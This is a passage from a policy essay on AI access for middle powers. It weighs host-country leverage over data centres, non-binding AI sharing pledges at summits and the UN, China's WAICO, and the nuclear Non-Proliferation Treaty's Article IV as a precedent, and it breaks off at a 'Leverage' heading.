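The host's other recourse is to cut off the power. Suppose an AI company uses 20 gigawatts worldwide and one host supplies 1 of them. If the host cuts the supply, the company loses 5 per cent of its capacity until it finds a replacement. Epoch AI estimates that the first two buildings in Abu Dhabi each took about a year and a half to build. A loss that long would hurt a company that doesn't have enough chips to meet demand. The 17 megawatts planned for Britain would be less than a tenth of one per cent of the total, so the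 company could ignore their loss.

Ten countries hosting 1 gigawatt each could together threaten half of the company's capacity. But OpenAI for Countries signs a separate agreement with each country, and a host that cut off the company would have to expect another country to offer a site instead. Leicht's proposal would therefore be much stronger if several middle powers negotiated a common clause and agreed to treat a breach against one as a breach against all.

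Who owns the equipment also affects the threat, because a host that pays for everything gives up a hold over OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi will cost about $7.6 billion. If G42 owns the chips and OpenAI leaves, the Emirati side is left with an expensive data center and no tenant. If OpenAI owned the chips, the UAE would have billions of dollars of OpenAI's property on its soil, which is closer to the lasting hold that Schelling's kidnapper wanted over his victim.

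Because G42 owns the chips, it could run open models on them if OpenAI left. These would probably be weaker than OpenAI's best models, but hospitals and ministries could keep working. Many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, though, and the UAE has promised to cut its AI ties with China. The chips will also need spare parts and software updates, and within several years they will need replacing. Replacements require American licences, so the UAE can keep this fallback only if the US government agrees, although the fallback is meant to guard against that government.

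The Fable order was lifted quickly, which fits Leicht's expectation that companies will lobby to keep their foreign markets. But Anthropic was also lobbying for its American customers, whom it had cut off because it could not separate them from foreigners. That inability may have protected foreign users more than any contract would have. It may not last, because *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for companies by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as an escalation and advises AI developers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. With such controls in place, a government could cut off foreigners without affecting American voters.

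On this evidence, a data centre gives its host some leverage, but only if it is large, the company is short of computing power, and the contract lets the host use the chips for something else. The UAE may meet the first two conditions in a few years. Britain meets none of them, and its slow grid connections make it a poor candidate for such a deal. Proposed treaties for shared control would give hosts more secure control than a lease does.

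Some countries have better things to withhold. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, which the best AI chips need, and OpenAI signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK in October 2025 to secure supplies. Leicht argues that governments should block foreign takeovers of companies like these, because selling one could mean losing a bargaining position for decades. The UAE's strongest leverage may be its money. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports new agreements with Abu Dhabi in November and talks with Gulf funds about joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. A company that needs this much money has to take its investors' complaints seriously, but it would have less reason to if it became rich enough to do without their money.

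### Would companies keep selling anyway?

Perhaps middle powers are worrying too much, because American companies want foreign customers. A developer pays to train a model once, and every country that buys access helps to recover the cost. Britain is among OpenAI's five largest markets for both paid subscriptions and developers building on its models. Anthropic had released Fable to hundreds of millions of people. A company that withdrew from a country would lose its customers there to a competitor, or to China if the US government forced all American companies out.

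The record mostly supports this. Commercial pressure helped to end the diffusion rule, and the one general ban on foreign use of a released model lasted less than three weeks. British civil servants can use ChatGPT without a data centre in north-east England. In a market with several suppliers, commercial interest is probably a better guarantee of access to ordinary models than anything in the memoranda.

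It does not guarantee a good price, or any service for people who cannot pay. Commercial interest was also the reason OpenAI gave up its British chips. A company short of computing power will direct its supply to whatever earns the most, as when Brockman told OpenAI's staff to favour revenue over user growth.

The argument is also weakest for the models that would matter most. A company sells access to its best model as long as customers can make more money with it than the company could. Suppose a future model could design a profitable drug in a week. Its owner could rent the model to AstraZeneca, or use it to design the drug and sell that. Today the owner would choose to rent, because it has no factories, clinical trial experience or standing with regulators. If it acquired those, or if AI made them easy to acquire, it might earn more by keeping the model to itself, and no competitor would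 be close enough to punish it for doing so. Leicht advises middle powers to keep their factories and testing facilities and modernise them to work well with AI, but he concedes that the United States has every incentive to build its own and cut them out. He thinks the only certain protection would be for allied democracies to build a frontier model themselves, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years, and he doubts that they will.

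## Promises to share AI at summits and the United Nations

Most countries cannot offer an AI company a gigawatt of electricity or an investment in its next financing round, so they have to rely on what governments promise to everyone. Since 2023 governments have made such promises at four international AI summits and in the UN General Assembly, and nearly every country has supported at least one of the texts. None of the texts entitles a country to a specific sum of money, number of chips or AI model.

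### Four summits

The first summit met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 to discuss the dangers of the most capable models. Twenty-eight countries took part, including the United States and China, along with the European Union. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, they "resolve to intensify and sustain" their cooperation on those dangers, but only "welcome" policies that "could help developing countries strengthen AI capacity building". Welcoming a policy only expresses approval, so a government keeps its word even if nobody carries the policy out.

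Ministers at the Seoul summit in May 2024 were clearer. Representatives of 27 countries and the EU wrote, "We recognize that the benefits of AI should be shared equitably", in one of the three texts in the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). But they did not say who should share them. They used the stronger word "committed" for AI education and easier access to AI resources for small companies, universities and individuals, "while respecting and safeguarding intellectual property rights". That condition protects developers that do not want to hand over their models. China, which had joined the Bletchley Declaration, did not sign.

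In Paris in February 2025, 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed a statement on AI, but the United States and the UK refused. According to the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), the signatories stressed the "need and urgency" of helping developing countries build AI capacity, and made avoiding market concentration one of their priorities. They also announced that some of them had already launched a platform to support publicly owned data, models and technical help.

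The US vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a young industry, and the British government said that the statement was too vague about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Neither refusal was mainly about sharing, but the missing US signature mattered most because the companies that would have to share are mostly American.

The United States and the UK rejoined the endorsers at New Delhi in February 2026. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 89 endorsers, also including China, Russia and Iran, and The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that the total later reached 91 countries and organisations. The endorsers agreed that AI's promise is best realised "only when its benefits are shared by humanity".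 On access to AI resources, they "take note of" a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which they call "voluntary and non-binding".

In 2001 the UN General Assembly decided that "take note of" expresses neither approval nor disapproval in its own documents. The New Delhi summit was not a UN meeting, but diplomats draft summit texts in the same language. On that reading, 91 governments and organisations acknowledged the charter on access without endorsing it. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the declaration. AI companies made separate voluntary commitments at the summit, including one, according to Fortune, to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems. The data could show which countries are falling behind, but publishing it would not give those countries access to AI.

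New Delhi also tested an idea that Joanna Wiaterek and Jan Pieter Snoeij had proposed ten months earlier in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (2025). They suggested that India might demand better terms for poorer countries, because it was OpenAI's second-largest market and would host the next summit. India had about as much leverage as any developing country could have. It won large promises of investment in its own data centres, but the terms for other countries stayed voluntary.

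### The United Nations

In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, which the United States had drafted. The resolution called on governments to help developing countries gain access to safe AI systems, and invited companies to do the same. In July the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on AI capacity building, which also called for an open and non-discriminatory business environment for AI, an apparent reference to American chip controls. Both passed without a vote. Neither is binding, because the UN Charter lets the Assembly only make recommendations to members on these matters.

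In the Global Digital Compact, which world leaders adopted in September 2024, governments committed to create an international scientific panel on AI and to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They also asked the Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" for capacity building.

The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus in August 2025. The panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and publish a yearly report that may inform policy but not prescribe it. The resolution set the first Dialogue for July 2026 in Geneva and the second for 2027 in New York. The chairs summarise what governments say at each Dialogue, but the summaries do not commit any government to share anything.

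In February 2026 the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's members, with the United States and Paraguay against. That September the panel warned that AI safeguards were "unravelling", according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI.

Leaders at the UN that week talked mostly about control. Twenty-two countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing", while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, who runs the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. Aguirre welcomed the calls for capacity building,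 but he mentions no new money for it in his account.

| Text or meeting | Undertaking | To whom | Sum or date | Binding | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | "Welcome" policies that could build AI capacity | Developing countries | None | No | No body named |
| US-led UN resolution, March 2024 | Call for help with access to safe AI | Developing countries | None | No | No dedicated body |
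| Seoul, May 2024 | "Recognize" that benefits should be shared equitably; promote AI education | Everyone, including vulnerable groups | None | No | No body named |
| China-led UN resolution, July 2024 | Encourage capacity building | Developing countries | None | No | No dedicated body |
| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | Create the panel and Dialogue; develop options for a voluntary fund | All countries; the fund is for developing ones | Review in the session opening September 2027 | No | General Assembly |
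| China's capacity-building plan, September 2024 | Ten workshops and seminars | Developing countries | By the end of 2025 | No | No body named, but easy to count |
| Paris, February 2025 | Stress the need to help; launch a platform | Developing countries | None in the text | No | No body named |
| UN resolution, August 2025 | Set up the panel and Dialogue | All UN members | Dialogues in 2026 and 2027 | No duty to share | General Assembly |
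| New Delhi, February 2026 | "Take note of" a charter on access | All countries | None | No | No body named |
| First Global Dialogue, July 2026 | Discuss AI governance; chairs' summary | All UN members | None | No | General Assembly |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | Promote access to AI; match suppliers with buyers | Members, especially developing ones | No budget announced | Treaty, for states that ratify it | Its own Council |
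| 22-country declaration, September 2026 | Keep AI under human control | Everyone | None reported | No | None reported |

### "Voluntary" and "on mutually agreed terms"

A voluntary promise leaves the promiser free to decide later whether to act, how much to give and when to stop. It may still express a real intention, but recipients cannot claim a breach, because it creates no obligation. The five questions from the first section do not apply to a fund that nobody has to pay into.

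UN texts on technology often add that transfers should take place "on mutually agreed terms". In practice this mostly protects the technology's owner, though it also protects poor countries from having unsuitable technology forced on them. Suppose Kenya asks an American developer for the weights of its best model, and the developer refuses or names a price that Kenya cannot pay. Because the two sides have not agreed on terms, every government that supported the text has kept its promise. American diplomats have long insisted on wording of this kind. The four summit declarations do not use the phrase because they do not promise to transfer technology.

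*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposes combining redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with capacity building, and controls to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. The controls are hard to object to, since nobody should send a model that can design a pathogen to every country that asks. But they give the model's owner a respectable reason to refuse whenever refusing is convenient, unless someone else decides what counts as dangerous, as the US government did for Claude Fable 5.

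### The money

The organisers backed the Paris platform with a foundation called Current AI, which launched with $400 million from governments, charities and companies including Google. They said they hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years. The declaration does not mention these figures or require the backers to report what they have paid. At the same summit, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in AI in France, more than 250 times the foundation's initial funding.

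The UN has found it harder to start its own fund. In 2024 an advisory body appointed by Guterres proposed a global AI fund that would accept cash and in-kind contributions such as computing power. In New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres put the target at $3 billion, which he said was less than 1 per cent of one technology company's annual revenue. He was still asking for contributions, 17 months after the Compact had asked for financing options.

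The fund would be small even if it raised its full $3 billion. At the estimated cost of Stargate UAE's first phase, that would buy about 80 megawatts of data centre capacity, or 0.6 megawatts for each of 130 developing countries. The fund is mainly for training, local-language data and rented computing power, where the money would go further. But the first stake in Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund was worth more than 20 times the full $3 billion when the company went public.

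The largest specific promise came from a middle power, the United Arab Emirates, which pledged $1 billion for AI projects in Africa at the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025. Emirati agencies choose the projects, so an African government is in the same position as an applicant to the OpenAI Foundation. If the UAE and the backers of Current AI pay in full, their pledges will total $1.4 billion, less than half of what Guterres wants for the UN fund.

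The General Assembly can bind its members financially only by dividing the UN's expenses among them, and a country that falls two years behind on its dues can lose its vote. If members agreed to treat the AI fund as a UN expense, the United States, which pays 22 per cent of the regular budget, would owe $660 million of the $3 billion. That money would be hard to collect. In early 2026 the United States already owed more than $2 billion to the regular budget, and it has usually paid just enough to keep its vote. A member that powerful can fall behind on a legal debt without much consequence, even before anyone has a decisive advantage.

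Other proposals go through the G20, which has the advantage of including the United States and China as well as the UK, Japan, South Korea and Canada. But the G20 works by consensus, and its host largely sets the agenda. The United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit and is the host in 2026. According to Görgen (2026) in *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, Altman has proposed an alternative, an international forum led by Washington that would set standards and give access to the technology only to those who follow them. The conditions Görgen describes would bind recipients while suppliers kept their discretion. The idea resembles the bargain behind the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Görgen is not a neutral critic, because he advises the industry ministry of Brazil, which has joined China's rival organisation.

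### China's offer

China made its first detailed offer in September 2024, two months after its UN resolution. Its capacity-building plan for developing countries included a promise to hold ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025. That is a small commitment for a country with China's resources, but participants would keep what they learned. It is also the only promise in the table that an outsider could check by counting the events held by the deadline.

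Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, warning of an AI "monopoly". The offer at the time included training, research partnerships and sharing of open-source models, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The organization is an independent intergovernmental body that aims to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

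By November the organisation had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, as Yicai's *中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) reports. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said the organisation would focus on practical cooperation with the Global South so that all countries could share in AI's "dividends". Russia accepted the agreement later that month. Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November as the agreement's effective date, though that date may apply only to Russia.

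SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, listed 37 WAICO members in August in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). They include Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil, South Africa, Kenya and Serbia. The UK, Japan, South Korea, Canada and India had not joined by then. SESEC describes a Council that makes decisions, a Secretariat that carries them out, and three priorities: capacity building, matching supply with demand, and support for the UN's work on AI.

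The agreement is a treaty, so unlike the summit texts, it binds the states that ratify it. But it binds them only to its terms, and the stated aims are nearly as loose as those of the summits. Matching supply with demand is useful, but trade fairs do the same, and the sellers will mostly be Chinese. China's announcements of the signing and ratification gave no budget or figures for what members will pay or receive, and in August the organisation was still settling its leadership and governance.

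SESEC notes that most of the organisation's members have limited technological capabilities, and asks whether the organisation will lead to real pluralism or to the adoption of Chinese standards. These members could outvote China on the Council but could not make it keep its promises. If China became dominant in AI, they would have little leverage over it beyond access to their markets and their votes at the UN. Guterres was more hopeful, saying at the Shanghai conference that every nation "needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). But membership gives a country more influence when the other members need its cooperation.

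China's best contribution may be the open models its companies publish, which need no organisation to share them. Beijing cannot switch off a downloaded copy the way Washington switched off Fable. But the companies could stop publishing new models, and no summit or treaty text obliges them to continue.

The United States has meanwhile asked its partners for firmer commitments. In November it signed a declaration on AI supply chains with nine countries, including the UK, Japan, South Korea and the UAE. They will work together to stop the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). ("SI", for super intelligence, is the US government's current name for AI.) The report mentions no promise to give the partners access to American models in return. When asked about the declaration, China's foreign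 ministry said the technology should benefit all humanity.

### Do soft promises harden into law?

Defenders of these texts argue that international law often starts with non-binding declarations. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 was not binding, but its principles went into two binding treaties in 1966. A vague text can get rivals to accept a principle, and each later meeting has to start from it. If the first text had contained a formula for payment, most rich countries would not have signed it.

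AI governance already offers some evidence for this. The Compact was not binding, but within a year the Assembly had created the panel, and within two the panel was publishing warnings that the most powerful member state did not want. However, a panel of 40 experts costs little, so c in the inequality is close to zero and even a small V is enough for governments to keep the promise. The same document's promise of money has a much higher c and has so far produced only a target. Governments seem to keep the cheap parts of non-binding texts and postpone the expensive ones, as one would expect if the texts added little to V or L.

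American policy is further evidence for this. The United States supported the Bletchley and Seoul texts and led the 2024 resolution. It then refused to sign the Paris statement, endorsed New Delhi's, voted against the panel's members and rejected international governance of AI altogether. The other governments still welcomed it back at New Delhi, and the nine partners signed its supply-chain declaration nine months later. If nonbinding texts create expectations, disappointing them should have consequences, but so far the United States has faced almost no visible ones, even though it still has serious rivals.

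Wiaterek and Snoeij point to two older cases, genetic resources and outer space, where international agreements to share benefits did little to reduce imbalances of power. In the first, governments agreed in 1992 to share the benefits of using plants, animals and microbes from other countries. More than 30 years later they set up the Cali Fund, to which companies that profit from genetic data should pay 1 per cent of their profits or 0.1 per cent of their revenue, though payment is voluntary. The first reported contribution, in late 2025, was $1,000.

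Outer space is the more telling case, because a non-binding declaration became law. In 1963 the General Assembly declared that states should explore space for the benefit of all mankind, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 made this a legal obligation. But the treaty does not specify how much states must share or who can claim a share. When a later agreement on the Moon called for "equitable sharing" of its resources, fewer than 20 states joined, and none of them was the United States, Russia or China. In 1996 the Assembly declared that states were free to decide every aspect of their cooperation in space on a "mutually acceptable basis".

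A principle can be written into law without becoming more specific. For recipients, a formula for contributions matters more than the legal status of the text, and governments are most likely to agree on one while the leading states still want something from the others. Governments will review the Compact in the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027. A group of middle powers could propose there that countries contribute to the AI fund on a fixed scale, as they already do to the UN's budget, and could pay their own shares first.

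## The nuclear bargain on peaceful uses

Governments have once before made a binding promise to share a dangerous technology with almost the whole world. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968, countries gave up nuclear weapons and gained a legal right to peaceful nuclear technology. Some of them had leverage because they could have built a bomb instead. The treaty has 191 parties and is still in force, so its record is probably the best test of how well a right of access holds when suppliers become reluctant to share.

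### What the treaty promised

The treaty let the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, the UK, France and China) keep their weapons. Every other member promised in Article II never to acquire one, and in Article III to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that nobody diverts it to weapons.

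In return, Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. The first paragraph of Article IV protects the "inalienable right" of all parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination and in conformity with Articles I and II" (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). In the second paragraph, all parties undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information". Parties "in a position to do so" must also help to develop peaceful uses elsewhere (reprinted by the International Peace Institute, 2010).

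The drafters were generous in principle. The preamble, reproduced in NTI's *Understanding the text of the treaty*, says the benefits open to all parties include technological by-products of the nuclear powers' weapons work. Article V also promised them cheap access to peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers in the 1960s hoped to use for digging canals. The idea proved impractical, and no country ever received that access.

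Article IV specifies who is owed the promise more clearly than any AI pledge does, but it sets no amount and has no enforcer. IAEA inspectors check whether recipients are keeping their side of the treaty, but no inspector checks whether suppliers are sharing as fully as possible.

### Two readings of the same words

Most of the argument concerns two technologies, enrichment and reprocessing. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily, from 0.7 per cent in natural uranium to the 3 to 5 per cent that most power reactors need. Reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel. A country that can do either can make its own reactor fuel and also the core of a bomb.

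Christopher Ford set out the suppliers' view in *NPT Article IV* (2005), a speech he gave as a senior US State Department official. The developing countries' view is in the Non-Aligned Movement's *Statement by The Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026), which Indonesia delivered at that year's review conference for the movement's members in the treaty.

| | Ford, for the United States | Non-Aligned Movement |
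|---|---|---|
| "Inalienable right" | Depends on obeying the rest of the treaty, and gives no right to receive any particular technology | Includes the full national fuel cycle, so enrichment and reprocessing too |
| "Fullest possible exchange" | The word "possible" shows that cooperation may be limited | The conference should reject any restrictions on exchange for peaceful uses |
| Export controls | Consistent with Article IV | Undue restrictions persist, partly through groups that most developing countries cannot join |
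| Guaranteed fuel supplies | A fair substitute for a country's own enrichment plant | Need caution, and must not discriminate |

Ford's reading fits the treaty's text better. The treaty does not oblige any supplier to sell a particular machine to a particular country, and "in conformity with" is a real condition. But under his reading, the supplier judges whether that condition is met. He said suppliers should withhold help if they "believe" that it would encourage proliferation, or that the customer has a weapons programme. A customer who disagrees has no court or panel to appeal to. The Non-Aligned Movement's reading would remove that discretion, but suppliers would then have to sell enrichment plants to governments they had good reason to distrust.

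The wording let both sides sign in 1968 without settling the question. It resembles the "mutually agreed terms" of UN texts on technology transfer, but it is part of a binding treaty.

### What recipients received

The IAEA's technical cooperation programme trains specialists, supplies equipment and sends advisers. The Vienna Group of Ten (2024), which includes Australia, Canada and Norway, counted 146 countries that had taken part, 35 of them among the world's least developed. The programme's main fund has had a target of roughly €90 million a year this decade, or about €600,000 per country if spread evenly. Contributions are voluntary, and the IAEA keeps a list of projects it has approved but cannot pay for. The Non-Aligned Movement wants a higher target to cover them.

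The money has helped medicine and farming a great deal. In the 1990s, the IAEA helped wipe out the tsetse fly on Zanzibar's main island by releasing males sterilised with radiation, which freed the island's cattle from a deadly disease. Plant breeders use radiation to produce new crop varieties, and hospitals use it to treat cancer. But when the IAEA launched a cancer programme in 2022, over half a century after the treaty took effect, more than 20 African countries still had no radiotherapy machine.

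A single power reactor can cost more than the technical cooperation fund raises in decades. Bangladesh's first nuclear plant, which has two reactors, is priced at about $12.65 billion, more than the whole fund would raise in a century. Russia is building the plant and lending most of the money.

At the end of 2024, six developing countries outside the former Soviet bloc that had joined the treaty as non-nuclear-weapon states were operating power reactors: Argentina, Brazil, Mexico, South Africa, Iran and the United Arab Emirates. They had 14 reactors between them, while India and Pakistan, which never signed, had more than 25. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa built their first reactors before they joined in the 1990s. Money and a willing seller seem to have mattered more than treaty membership.

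South Korea is the best case for the treaty. It was still poor when it ratified in 1975, after the United States and Canada had made clear that reactor sales depended on ratification. It now runs 26 reactors and has exported four to the UAE. Ford could also cite 21 American agreements that allowed exports of reactors and fuel to 45 parties, and American support for medicine, farming and water management in more than 100 countries.

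Nuclear suppliers have been fairly good at sharing things that are cheap or that somebody will pay for, but much more reluctant to share enrichment and reprocessing technology, which would have made recipients independent of them.

### How suppliers narrowed the right

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India had not signed the treaty, so the test broke no promise under it, but it showed how easily civilian help could lead to a bomb. The main exporters began meeting in London the next year and became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group has 48 members, and most recipient countries are not among them. It makes decisions by consensus and publishes guidelines that each member applies through its own export law.

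The treaty itself sets some export conditions. Article III bars members from supplying nuclear material or specialised equipment to countries without nuclear weapons unless IAEA safeguards cover it. The Zangger Committee (2026), a suppliers' body older than the Nuclear Suppliers Group, keeps the list of items this rule applies to. Since 1992 the Group's members have generally required safeguards on all of a customer's nuclear activities, not just on the goods they sell.

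In his 2005 speech Ford presented President George W. Bush's proposal to limit transfers of enrichment and reprocessing technology to countries that already had full-scale working plants. Other countries that obeyed the treaty would get fuel at reasonable cost. Canada and others objected to permanently dividing countries into those with plants and those without. In 2011 the group instead agreed on criteria for buyers. A buyer must be a treaty member in good standing and accept extra inspections, with an allowance for Argentina and Brazil, which inspect each other. Even qualified buyers should normally receive the equipment as a sealed "black box", without the knowledge needed to copy it.

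This caution has a sound technical basis. Under ordinary assumptions about waste, enriching natural uranium to 4 per cent takes about three-quarters of the work needed to reach the 90 per cent typical of weapons, and enriching it to 60 per cent takes about 98 per cent of that work. A country with a large civilian plant has therefore already done most of the enrichment needed for a bomb, whatever its intentions.

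The United States also narrows the right country by country, through the cooperation agreements that American law requires before companies can export reactors or fuel. In its 2009 agreement, the UAE gave up enrichment and reprocessing on its territory in exchange for a clause that lets it ask for new terms if Washington offers another Middle Eastern country a better deal. Few other governments have accepted the same restriction. South Korea resisted it for years. In November 2025 the United States said it supported a process leading to South Korean enrichment for civilian use, in the same document that set out South Korea's promises to invest hundreds of billions of dollars in American industry.

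The rules loosened most for a country outside the treaty. In September 2008, after heavy American lobbying, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the requirement to have safeguards on all its nuclear activities. India placed 14 of its 22 reactors under inspection and kept the rest for its own purposes, including weapons. It could then import uranium and reactors while keeping its bombs, a better deal than any developing country got by signing the treaty. Supporters argued that India would never disarm, had not spread its technology, and would accept more inspection than before. But India was also a large market and a useful partner against China. In May the Non-Aligned Movement was still demanding a complete ban on nuclear transfers to countries outside the treaty.

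### Iran

Iran joined the treaty in 1970 and claims a right to enrich under Article IV. It hid an enrichment plant from inspectors until an opposition group exposed it in 2002, and in 2005 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Ford concluded that Iran, as a violator, could not invoke Article IV. Iran replied that foreign suppliers had repeatedly proved unreliable, including Eurodif, a French-led enrichment company in which it held a stake.

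Under a 2015 agreement, Iran accepted tight limits on uranium enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the agreement in 2018 under its next president, while inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying. Iran could do little to punish the breach except enrich more uranium, and it began to exceed the limits the following year.

By 2026 Iran had enriched uranium to near weapons grade while insisting that its programme was civilian, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). The United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran has since kept inspectors out of them. American and Israeli air strikes began a wider war on 28 February 2026. Iran did more than any other country to discredit the broad reading of Article IV, but its experience gives other governments a reason to want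 fuel that nobody else controls.

### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The IAEA tried to meet that concern with a reserve of low-enriched uranium. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett if governments added $100 million. The United States, the European Union, the UAE, Kuwait and Norway gave most of the rest. The reserve opened in 2017 at a metal plant in eastern Kazakhstan, and by the end of 2019 it held 90 tonnes, about enough for the first fuel load of one large reactor.

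A country can buy uranium from the IAEA's fuel bank if its supply has stopped for reasons that are neither commercial nor technical and it cannot replace that supply on the market. It must have IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material and no unresolved finding against it. The IAEA's Director General applies these criteria, which the agency's board agreed in advance. The country pays the market price so that the IAEA can refill the bank. It does not have to give up its right to enrich uranium.

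The IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan is better designed than anything governments have promised on AI, because the uranium already exists, the IAEA owns it, and the rules for releasing it do not require the original supplier to change its mind. But the bank could supply a country with several reactors for only a short time. The uranium still has to go to a factory that makes fuel rods for that type of reactor, and the supplier who cut the country off may own the factory. Shipments leave Kazakhstan through Russia or China. A government in dispute with the IAEA over inspections would probably not qualify, though such governments are the most likely to lose their supplier.

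No country is publicly known to have drawn on the bank. The bank could be deterring suppliers from withholding fuel to apply political pressure, but a simpler explanation is that a country that falls out with one supplier can usually buy from another. Several companies sell enriched uranium, and Ukraine moved its Soviet-designed reactors from Russian to Western fuel, although that took years of testing.

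### The 2026 Review Conference

The parties review the treaty roughly every five years, and the latest conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document. It was the third failure in a row, after 2015 and 2022. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the main obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on naming Iran, while Iran objected to being named and to the removal of a passage condemning the attacks on its facilities.

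The five recognised nuclear powers agreed on little else, but together they removed specific disarmament commitments from the draft. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that they also removed milder requests for transparency. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, had expired in February. The number of warheads in the world has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, which is a large part of what the non-nuclear states wanted. But most of the reduction came from deals between Washington and Moscow that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not require. A group of middle powers that includes Japan and Canada called progress "inadequate", above all on disarmament, in a paper published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

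Disputes over peaceful uses did not cause the conference's failure, though *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) still counted them among the unresolved divisions in November. The conference could not have enforced Article IV anyway, because it works by consensus and a supplier accused of withholding technology can block a finding against it. The treaty's obligations remain in force, as the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, pointed out after the meeting (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*, 2026). The parties will not hold another review until 2031.

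### An IAEA or an NPT for AI

In 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives the most detailed version of this idea. It explores four institutions, two of them modelled on the nuclear regime. An International AI Agency would monitor how countries regulate frontier models, and would promote research, access and benefit sharing. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only countries that met the agency's standards could import the most advanced chips.

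Belfield argues that AI suits this treatment better than nuclear technology does. Each dual-use good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. This would make the scheme easier to enforce, but mostly against recipients. If one nuclear supplier refuses a country, that country can often find another, but a country that lost access to the best AI chips might have no other supplier.

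Countries that face limits on American chips would benefit from clear standards that entitled them to buy. Britain and Japan can already buy the chips, so they would be accepting a new condition on something they have. Both groups would get permission to buy, at whatever price the seller sets. The chip agreement resembles the Nuclear Suppliers Group more than Article IV. Any benefits of the kind Article IV promises would depend on how well governments funded the agency's second task.

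Other treaty proposals would require more of the countries that sign. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews schemes that would regulate any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. Under one of them, only a joint international laboratory could train models above 10²³ operations. GPT-4, released in 2023, used about 2 × 10²⁵ by Belfield's figure, 200 times that limit. A middle power that signed would give up the right to train models far smaller than one already on sale when the treaty was drafted. The review leaves out global inequality because the proposals do not directly address it. That is reasonable in a paper about safety, but a government deciding whether to sign would want to know what it would get in exchange.

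### Leverage

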